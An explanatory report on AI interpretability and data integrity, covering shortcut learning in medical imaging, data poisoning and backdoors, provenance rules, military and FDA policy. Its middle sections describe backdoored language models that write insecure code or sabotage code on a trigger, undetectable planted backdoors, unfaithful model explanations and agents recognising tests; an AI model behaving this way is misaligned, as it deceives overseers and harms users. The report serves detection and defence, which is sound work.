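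Researchers building COVID-19 detectors in 2020 took nearly all their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach by combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from published papers and websites, with more than 112,000 NIH images without COVID-19. Any difference between the two sources was then a perfect clue to the diagnosis. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, failed similarly on images from the original sources, and simpler models failed too.

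Saliency maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers, the image borders and arrows added for publication. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. This moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the markers influenced the predictions.

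Testing at a new hospital had already shown that the networks failed, but it could not show why. Such testing can also miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. For example, the networks could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could score well at the second without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

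Newer work has found similar problems, though not in every dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for one suspected shortcut at a time. With these networks, it found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That suggests careful collection helps, at least against those two shortcuts. More data won't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. *RoentMod* names medical devices as another cause, since pacemakers and tubes can reveal a patient's condition.

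A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set came almost a year after the first, so the disease, the patients or the care may have changed.

#### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

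DeGrave and colleagues could recognise a left-right marker as irrelevant once they saw it highlighted. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and other researchers tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for. They planted shortcuts in training images and tried three types of post hoc explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts, such as a blurred background, that aren't visible objects. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model wasn't using.

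A simple count might have worked better for the X-rays in Zech's study. Tabulating the pneumonia labels by hospital before training would have shown a rate of 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another, which made the hospital a strong clue to the diagnosis. This check requires a record of where each image came from, but no access to the network. DeGrave and colleagues ask researchers to publish such details routinely.

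### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. One aim is to plant a backdoor that a particular trigger in the input activates. All three kinds of integrity can matter here. An intruder who alters a stored file violates the first. Someone who publishes a misleading web page may not alter anybody's files, and a developer who later copies that page has an exact copy of a corrupt original.

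In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupt documents were enough to plant a trigger that made a language model produce gibberish. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

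For this kind of trigger, the experiment undermines the natural assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets safer. It doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more harmful or complicated behaviour, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion weights. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

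Spot checks are unlikely to find so few corrupt documents. If 250 out of 100 million documents are corrupt, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of coming across one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million, by the same rule of three that applies to failure-free testing, and would still have to recognise a corrupt document when reading it.

#### What people have found inside models

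Researchers have had some success detecting backdoor behavior in models with a known backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built language models that wrote insecure code or expressed hostility when their input contained a trigger. Simple linear probes on the models' activations detected almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had fitted the probes on general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the trigger.

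The probe is a promising way to monitor a model in use, but it can't certify one beforehand because it reacts only once the trigger has appeared. The researchers also warned that a backdoor they had deliberately trained might be unusually easy to detect. The same doubt applies to the later Anthropic work in which words such as "secretly" showed up inside a model trained to sabotage code.

Attribution methods have done worse. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution and saliency methods on it. The methods often failed to highlight a trigger even when given images that contained it, which an inspector normally wouldn't have.

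#### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve on these results, but in some cases there is a mathematical limit. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest contractor could train a model for a client and leave behind a trigger that the client can't find. They proved two versions of this:

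- For any type of model, the trigger can be undetectable to a client who can only run the model on chosen inputs. No efficient procedure will find even one input on which the altered model and an honest one differ.
- For certain simple training methods, the trigger can stay undetectable even if the client inspects every weight and all the training data.

"Efficient" means within a realistic amount of computing time. The proofs, like much of modern cryptography, assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. If this assumption holds, even a perfect interpretability tool would fail on these models unless it could solve such problems.

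The second result is more worrying for interpretability, but its scope is narrow. It covers particular methods that begin with random features, not today's large language models. It also assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, which is much more than being able to add 250 documents to the training data. Many real backdoors may therefore be detectable. But the theorem means that no one can promise in general that inspecting a finished model will reveal every trigger, so a buyer who doesn't trust the contractor needs some assurance about how the contractor trained the model. Goldwasser and other colleagues offered a partial solution in 2024, when they showed that a backdoor can be removed without being found in some restricted classes of model.

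### Records, signatures and locks

Security measures protect the process that produces a model. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature attaches somebody's identity to the hash, so a hospital can verify that it received the model the developer released. A provenance record lists where each item of data came from and what people have done to it since.

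None of these would have caught the asthma pattern. A hospital could have signed the pneumonia records, restricted access to them and logged every use, and the model would still have learned the same pattern.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one that the signer released | Whether the signer's data were any good |
| Access control and audit trail | Who could change the data, and who did | Faults that were there from the start |
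| Provenance record | Where each item came from | Whether the source was honest or typical |
| Test at a new site | How well the model works there | Why it fails, and shortcuts that also work there |
| Reading a simple model | Every pattern the model uses | Which of the patterns are wrong for this use |
| Inspecting a large network | Some of the patterns it uses | Whether a shortcut or trigger remains |

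The measures also complement each other. If a saliency map highlights a hospital's marker, a provenance record shows which images carry it. If a developer discovers that one website supplied corrupt documents, the record shows which models need retraining. NIST suggests going further and tracing a system's decisions back to subsets of its training data.

Official guidance on AI data security focuses on the first four rows of the table, especially the first three. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This voluntary guidance covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and drift, in which inputs gradually diverge from the training data. It recommends hashes, signatures, provenance records and access controls,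 along with monitoring for drift. Because drift is a problem of representativeness, the guidance extends beyond tampering.

Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for 2026 could make some of these practices compulsory for military suppliers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the section directs the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework has to address data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data. It covers the model's weights and source code, and the data and methods used to develop the model. Contractors who develop, store or host such systems will have to comply once the department changes its purchasing rules.

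That may take years. The act required a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring compare the framework with the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with a provision in the 2020 act and became final only in autumn 2025.

The department has moved faster on its own software. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, the department can use these records to look up which software the model helped write, but it has to find the backdoor by other means.

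### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

Drug manufacturing is unusual because its regulators have proposed checking the records, the representativeness of the data and the model's reasons together. The proposal is Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates. At the same time, they revised the rules on documentation and computer systems, which cover electronic signatures, audit trails and the integrity of records more generally.

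The 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a neural network to reject cracked vials. The manufacturer would have to:

1. Describe the vials the network will see, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups such as type of defect.
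2. Test it on representative vials from every subgroup, with labels verified to a very high standard.
3. Keep the test data away from the people who train the network, and log every access and change.
4. Record which features of the test images contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable.
5. Have somebody review whether those features are relevant before approving the test results.

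The last two steps could catch a fault that the others miss. If all the cracked vials in the factory's collection came from one production line with a brighter lamp, the network might learn to reject vials with glare. A heat map that highlights the glare instead of the crack would give the reviewer a reason to collect new test images.

The draft doesn't require the manufacturer to check that the heat map shows what the network relied on. The map might highlight the crack and satisfy the reviewer even if the network relied on the glare. The requirement would be stronger if the manufacturer also had to edit the image, for example by removing the glare, and confirm that the decision stayed the same.

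These are still proposals. The draft received about 1,300 public comments (EMA, 2026), and *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) still called it a draft on 13 August. SciLife, a software vendor, reports that EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

The main open question is whether to allow language models. Draft Annex 22 permits only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes generative AI from critical applications. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for a workshop in June and July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for relaxing these limits. EMA asked experts whether safeguards could make the excluded models acceptable, and whether protection against tampering belongs in Annex 22 or in the rules on computer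 systems.

Drapeau argues that the draft's requirements are a poor fit for language models. A manufacturer can't establish that its test data are independent if it doesn't know what text the model trained on, and the reasons a language model gives may be rationalisations after the fact. The hint experiments on chains of thought support the second point. A language model's written explanation for rejecting a batch would be easier to review than a heat map, but the reviewer would have less reason to believe it.

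## National security: weapons, command and intelligence analysis

Most people can't see the records of a military AI system, and enemies study such systems to find ways to make them fail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, has described what interpretability should mean in these conditions. Its *AI Forge*, a guide for university research teams published in June 2026, defines AI interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans.

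The definition covers both the mechanism and the meaning of an output, which NIST treats separately. It also includes impacts, which most definitions leave out. For example, an analyst might understand exactly why a network labelled a truck as a missile launcher without knowing that another program moves trucks with that label to the top of a strike list.

DARPA's stated goal is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that suit the user's role and help people understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and oversee it. Researchers should measure how well explanations do this with benchmarks relevant to real missions. An explanation that satisfies a scientist would also have to help a user, such as an officer on watch, catch a mistake in the time available.

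DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. They chose the research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA funds the work on the grounds that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. That is only partly true of interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have run research teams on it for years, but it is more plausible for work on military sensors and missions.

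### What DARPA wants and what exists

Many current methods support only statements such as "this feature mattered". DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress and how they change during operation, so that operators can predict what a model will do. Most existing methods are what DARPA calls academic proofs of concept. The spider experiment, for example, worked on most of a small set of short prompts that the researchers had written. An operator would need comparable results on inputs nobody had chosen in advance, perhaps from a damaged camera.

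DARPA also wants to explain failures that appear only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, plans supply convoys. On Monday it misreads a report and notes that a destroyed bridge is open, and on Thursday it sends forty trucks there. An investigator could restart the agent many times from saved points in its record. To use invented numbers, the agent might send the trucks to the bridge in 5% of runs started just before the note and 30% of runs started just after it. About 35 runs from each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure rate jumps only once in a record of 1,000 steps, the investigator could find the step responsible in about ten rounds by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the jump.

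This procedure needs a saved copy of the agent's notes at every step, the same version of the model and a realistic simulation of the outside world. If either of two notes was enough to cause the mistake, the procedure would find only the earlier one. DARPA describes existing black-box methods as suited to short interactions, and wants tools that monitor systems continuously and keep verifiable records.

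No army can assign a research team to every output, so DARPA wants software that automatically explains outputs to different users and works with text, images, audio and other sensor data. Because such software could produce fluent but unfaithful explanations and encourage too much trust, DARPA also asks for continuous verification. Any language model will write explanations on request, but verifying them is much harder, as the experiments with hints and chains of thought showed.

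DARPA wants people to be able to trace how an AI agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When a monitor detects odd behaviour, interpretability tools should suggest causes that people can test. One idea is a library of behavioural "fingerprints" that would identify common failures or point to the training process responsible. Developers can already log an agent's messages and tool calls to see what it did, but the log alone doesn't establish why.

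DARPA's list also includes evaluating AI systems that do science, which is closer to peer review than to interpretability. Experts can check a proof or a program without knowing how a model found it, but they have more trouble judging a proposed experiment or a theory in a field where the model draws on more knowledge than they have. DARPA wants packages of evidence that identify errors and combine uncertain human and machine judgements, and it wants researchers to test the automated judges too. A side aim of the causal work, extracting new concepts from models trained on scientific data, is more clearly connected to interpretability.

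### From "traceable" to "steerable"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, including through transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A project could meet much of this requirement by keeping good records of how it trained and tested a network, even if nobody could explain why the network produced a particular output.

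The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats the principles and adds a stronger phrase. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that people must be able to do the explaining, so an engineer who can explain the weapon may be enough, even if the operator's screen shows no explanation. The directive doesn't define "explainable". It asks for a design that is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so the amount of explanation can vary from weapon to weapon.

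Separate rules require the operator's controls to be readily understandable, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Even with these controls, an operator might not know why the weapon selected one vehicle instead of another.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, said that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, which became AI Forge.

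The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has other priorities, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy emphasises speed, measures new AI capabilities by their effect on missions and makes the objectivity of models a primary criterion for buying them. Under the strategy, "responsible AI" also requires models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

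That last point led to a dispute with Anthropic, a supplier. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. Although the dispute was about permitted uses, it could also affect how well the department can examine the models. A developer often has the best tools for examining its own model, so a customer who falls out with the developer may lose access to them.

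*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June, replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The words "interpretability" and "explainability" do not appear in it. A system could meet much of what it requires even if nobody understood how the system worked.

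| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Does it require understanding the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | No, tests under those conditions can measure it |
| Robustness | It maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | No, but tests can cover only some of those circumstances |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | No, further training can do this without explaining anything |
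| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Partly, since people must recognise a fault before they can correct it |

NSPM-11 also gave the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, until 3 September 2026 (90 days) to update Directive 3000.09. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions, because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The January 2023 text still appears to be the newest public version. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans for a new military command for drones and other unmanned systems, but did not mention a new directive. The command should begin initial operations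 by 1 October 2027. An update that followed NSPM-11's vocabulary might drop "explainable", though NSPM-11 does not require that.

#### How closely projects follow the principles

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

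Ten projects are too few to estimate reliably how common these problems are. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The survey also covered responsible AI in general, so it doesn't show whether anyone could explain the systems' outputs.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the director of GAO's review told KJZZ that a memo has less force than a department instruction. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that promotes responsible AI, but only three were filled by February 2026, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Directive 3000.09 had given the division's parent office the job of helping to turn the ethical principles into concrete, testable requirements. Without such requirements, neither a project manager nor an inspector has a definite way to show whether a weapon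 is "explainable by relevant personnel".

#### NATO and the United Kingdom

Allied policies also rely heavily on the word "appropriate". The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares their wording on human control. The UK's 2024 rules call for appropriate human oversight, while NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. Putting a competent person in charge of a system could satisfy either policy, even if that person can't explain the system's outputs.

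NATO and the UK both have separate provisions on understanding AI. NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The UK's 2022 principles require relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and require designers to build in ways to gain that understanding. The British wording is more demanding than that of Directive 3000.09, which calls for explainable technologies and data sources but doesn't mention individual outputs.

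### A target nominated from imagery

Suppose an accrediting authority, the office that decides whether the military may use a system, has approved a network that searches aerial images for mobile missile launchers. The network marks a vehicle beside a farmhouse with a score of 0.92. An analyst examines the image, and a commander decides whether to strike. If the strike kills a farmer and the vehicle turns out to be a tractor, an investigator will have to find out why.

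Software already does the first part of this work. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to GAO.

Directive 3000.09 may not cover such software. The directive applies only to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, but a separate program that sends a list of targets to headquarters may fall outside it. Even if the directive applies, semi-autonomous weapons don't need its special review by three senior officials. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire,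 including incidents that result from targeting recommendations.

The analyst has to know what a mark from the network means in this particular area. Suppose it finds 95% of launchers and wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles, and the area contains 5 launchers among 2,000 vehicles. On average it will mark 4.75 launchers and 19.95 other vehicles. The probability that a marked vehicle is a launcher is therefore

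$$\frac{4.75}{4.75+19.95} \approx 0.19$$

Although the network is quite accurate, it is wrong about roughly four of every five vehicles it marks. Neither the score of 0.92 nor any explanation of how the network computed it shows this.

Now suppose a second report also places a launcher at the farm. Such reports are, say, 20 times as likely when a launcher is present as when it isn't. If the second report is independent of the image, the probability rises to

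$$\frac{20 \times 4.75}{20 \times 4.75+19.95} \approx 0.83$$

If the report's author merely read the network's nomination and passed it on, the probability is still 0.19. A source trail, which records where each piece of information came from, lets the analyst check whether this happened. It would also show that the image was six hours old, so the vehicle had had plenty of time to leave.

A heat map gives an analyst narrower information. Suppose it highlights a net stretched over the vehicle. Armies hide launchers under camouflage nets, but farmers use nets against hail, so the analyst has a reason to look again. To test whether the net raised the score, someone has to remove the net from the image with software and rerun the network. If the score falls to 0.30, the net probably mattered, although the edit itself might have lowered the score.

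The accrediting authority has time to run a better causal test. It could park 100 ordinary trucks in a field and photograph each one with and without a net. If the network marks 2 of the trucks without nets and 40 with them, it has learned a shortcut. The authority could then demand retraining or forbid the system's use in farming areas.

| Recipient | Heat map | Source trail | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
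| Analyst, who asks whether this is a launcher | Shows where to look again | Shows the image's age and whether reports are independent | Helps if software can run it in seconds |
| Commander, who asks whether the evidence justifies a strike | Little use | Essential, as a summary | Useful as a warning that nets cause false alarms |
| Accrediting authority, which asks where the system fails | Suggests what to test | Shows where training and test images came from | Essential |
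| Investigator, who asks what went wrong | Shows what the analyst saw, if the system saved it | Essential | Possible with the original image and model version |

Some of the commander's questions aren't about the network. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises the use of a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Even with a perfect account of why the network marked the vehicle, the commander wouldn't know whether there were children in the farmhouse.

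The investigator needs the version of the network that was running on the day. The White House wants to use contracts or other means to stop companies from materially modifying a system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves, which should make old versions easier to identify. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, but the records it requires concern AI as a programming tool and wouldn't necessarily cover the images used to train the launcher network. DARPA wants research on a fuller record from which officials could tell exactly what is running, what has changed since the last version and how the change affects the risk.

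### Standards for intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts had rules for explaining their judgements long before they had language models. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive also gives expressions of likelihood a fixed meaning:

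| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the farm example, the analyst should call a launcher "very unlikely" or "very likely" depending on whether the second report is independent. A mistake in the source trail can therefore reverse the judgement even when the network works as designed.

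Directive 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence and bars analysts from combining them in one sentence. Likelihood is the probability of the event, and confidence reflects the basis for the judgement, such as the quality of the sources. An analyst could write that the vehicle is very likely a launcher, and then in a separate sentence that she has low confidence because she has only one image and one second-hand report. Software companies often call a number like 0.92 a confidence score, but it isn't confidence in this sense, and it is a likelihood only if somebody has checked it against real outcomes.

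Language models make it harder to separate information from judgement. Suppose a model summarises 400 reports and concludes that a brigade will "likely" move within a week. Links to the reports let the analyst check whether the reports support the conclusion. The links don't show how the model reached it, but she may not need to know. If the reports justify the conclusion, she can adopt it as her own judgement and defend it in the normal way.

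Knowing how the model actually reached its conclusion matters more when it has left something out. If it ignored every report in one dialect, for example, links to the reports it did use wouldn't reveal the omission. The analyst could test for this by adding an invented report in that dialect with strong evidence against the move, then running the model again. If the conclusion and its wording stay the same, she has reason to read the dialect reports herself. She also needs to know how often conclusions the model calls "likely" come true. Of 100 such conclusions in the past, between 55 and 80 should have.

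### Who may receive an explanation

Secrecy can keep an explanation from people who need it. A full source trail for the farm might reveal how small an object a satellite can make out, or that a neighbour reported the launcher by telephone. The analyst may therefore see only part of it, the commander only a summary, and an allied pilot even less. Intelligence agencies already write the same report at different levels of classification, and they would need to do something similar with explanations of AI outputs.

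An explanation can be more sensitive than the output it explains. Enemies who learn that the model flagged a vehicle know only that it was detected. If they also learn that the score would have fallen to 0.30 without the camouflage net, they can make the next vehicle harder to detect by leaving the net off.

Secrecy can also conflict with faithfulness. DARPA wants safeguards that stop an agent from leaking information when it works with material at different levels of classification. If such an agent writes a summary for readers with a lower clearance, its real reason for a conclusion may be a report they aren't allowed to see. Giving them a different reason would mislead them. Telling them that the summary omits some evidence would be better, although sometimes even that would reveal too much.

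Outsiders learn little about how the Pentagon applies its rules. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department later declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and agencies will publish the new testing methods only where they consider it appropriate. University researchers may also have to work with unclassified substitutes for real missions, and a method that works on these could fail on the real data.

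The farmer's relatives have at least as strong a claim to an explanation as a refused loan applicant, but they may never learn more than the conclusion of an inquiry. But secrecy doesn't prevent the military from producing a full explanation for people with clearance. An investigator could compare the commander's summary with the complete record and report publicly on whether it was accurate. The public would still have to trust the investigator, which is easier if they don't work for the military. GAO's report is a modest example of such outside scrutiny.

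### Mission tests and the choice of what to buy

The military could rely on testing alone. Soldiers use missiles whose electronics they couldn't explain because other people have tested the missiles. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and new tests after software changes. The White House has ordered standard methods for testing AI and wants a test range for national security uses. A good mission test also measures how well the analyst and the network work together, which nobody can learn by studying the network's neurons.

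DARPA believes that results from today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict real-world performance, and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test. It wants testers to disrupt the system deliberately and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes instead of average performance. The case for using the system would combine these results with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment.

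An average test score is a particularly poor guide when an enemy can choose the inputs. Suppose the launcher network makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary vehicles but 60% of inflatable decoys, and decoys made up 1% of the test. Its overall error rate was

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 60\% \approx 1.6\%$$

If the enemy buys enough decoys to make up half of the network's inputs, the error rate rises to 30.5%. The network hasn't changed, and the test result was correct for the mixture of vehicles in the test.

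Testers could have discovered this by trying many more decoys, but they would have needed a reason to suspect that decoys were the problem. A causal test showing that the network relies on a vehicle's outline would have given them that reason. Interpretability methods can be valuable for finding such leads even though they miss a lot, because testers can check any lead on real vehicles.

The Federation of American Scientists memo goes further and recommends that federal agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI. For structured data, this policy would often reduce accuracy only a little, and a mechanic could check and dispute a scorecard's predictions about which trucks need repair. For imagery and language, there may be no interpretable system as accurate as the opaque ones, so an army that insisted on one might mistakenly strike more civilian vehicles, such as tractors.

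In those cases the buyer could favor suppliers that offer more access. A contract could guarantee that the military keeps every version of the model it has used, that the system saves its inputs and outputs, and that cleared experts may examine the weights and run causal tests. Without the weights, the experts could only edit images and replay an agent's record. The buyer can get such terms much more easily before it signs a contract than after an accident.

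A preference for interpretability might also encourage vendors to add attractive heat maps that reveal nothing. To guard against this, the buyer could prepare 200 edited images, half of which lower the network's score and half of which don't. The vendor would have to use its explanations to predict which images lower the score, without running the network on them. Someone guessing at random would get 115 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a result that good would be decent evidence that the explanations contain real information about the model. Showing that they help analysts would still require experiments with people.

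NSPM-11 tells agencies to acquire the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, which in practice favours large neural networks. It contains no preference for interpretable systems. It does not prevent a procurement officer from asking for the access terms or running the test with edited images, but somebody at the Pentagon would need the time and skill to do so. According to KJZZ, officials told GAO that they already wanted more access to experts on responsible AI.

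## Healthcare: clinicians, device regulators and patients

Hospitals withhold less information from their own staff than armies do, so a developer of medical software can usually show a doctor the evidence behind a recommendation. In the United States, doing so can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. This depends on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, although the law doesn't mention interpretability.

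### The independent-review test

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision-support software qualifies only if it meets all four conditions that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
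2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

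The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for and which patients it suits, listing the information it uses, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts for each patient and flag missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is complex or secret. They aren't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

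The fourth condition concerns the developer's intention, so nobody has to show that a particular doctor reviewed the basis for a recommendation. But FDA staff explained at a public briefing in March that the agency may ask for evidence from user tests if it doubts that users can review that basis (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

Under the FDA's guidance, software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor probably won't have time to review its reasons independently, and because automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The 2022 version placed this limit under the third condition. The FDA moved it to the fourth in a revision of 6 January 2026, then reissued the document on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgency.

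The revision also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the changes are helpful but not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

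The test in effect lets an explanation replace regulation. This is reasonable only if doctors catch bad recommendations when they can review the reasons for them.

### An alert, an X-ray model and a language model

Suppose a doctor prescribes a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, to a patient with asthma, and the hospital's software warns that the drug could be dangerous. The FDA lists software that gives this warning among its examples of software that isn't a device, provided it meets the fourth condition. The developer can meet that condition by showing the rule, the asthma diagnosis in the patient's record and a link to the drug's current label. The doctor then sees the evidence for the warning and the whole mechanism that produced it.

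An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts as a device even if it uses an equally simple rule, because it calls for an immediate decision. But FDA staff said at the March briefing that even some warnings about harm expected within 24 hours might not count as devices if the doctor has time to consider the reasons for the warning.

A model that analyses chest X-rays fails the law's first condition because it analyses an image, however well its developer explains it. It would still fail if it produced a heat map or let a radiologist follow the steps from findings to diagnosis. Software that reads the radiologist's written report can meet the condition, because the report counts as medical information.

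FDA staff said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. Two examples in the guidance suggest what "sufficiently" means. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the condition if it identifies the clinical guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and lists any missing information. Software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies does not meet it, because the doctor can't read the full studies or find out which ones best match the patient.

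A language model that printed only the titles of guidelines would therefore probably fail. A better version would quote the relevant passage and show the patient's test result next to the threshold in the guideline. The doctor could check both without knowing how the model chose its words. She would have more trouble noticing that the model had overlooked a scanned letter about a previous operation, since every citation might still be correct.

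| Condition | Asthma warning | Chest X-ray model | Language model citing guidelines |
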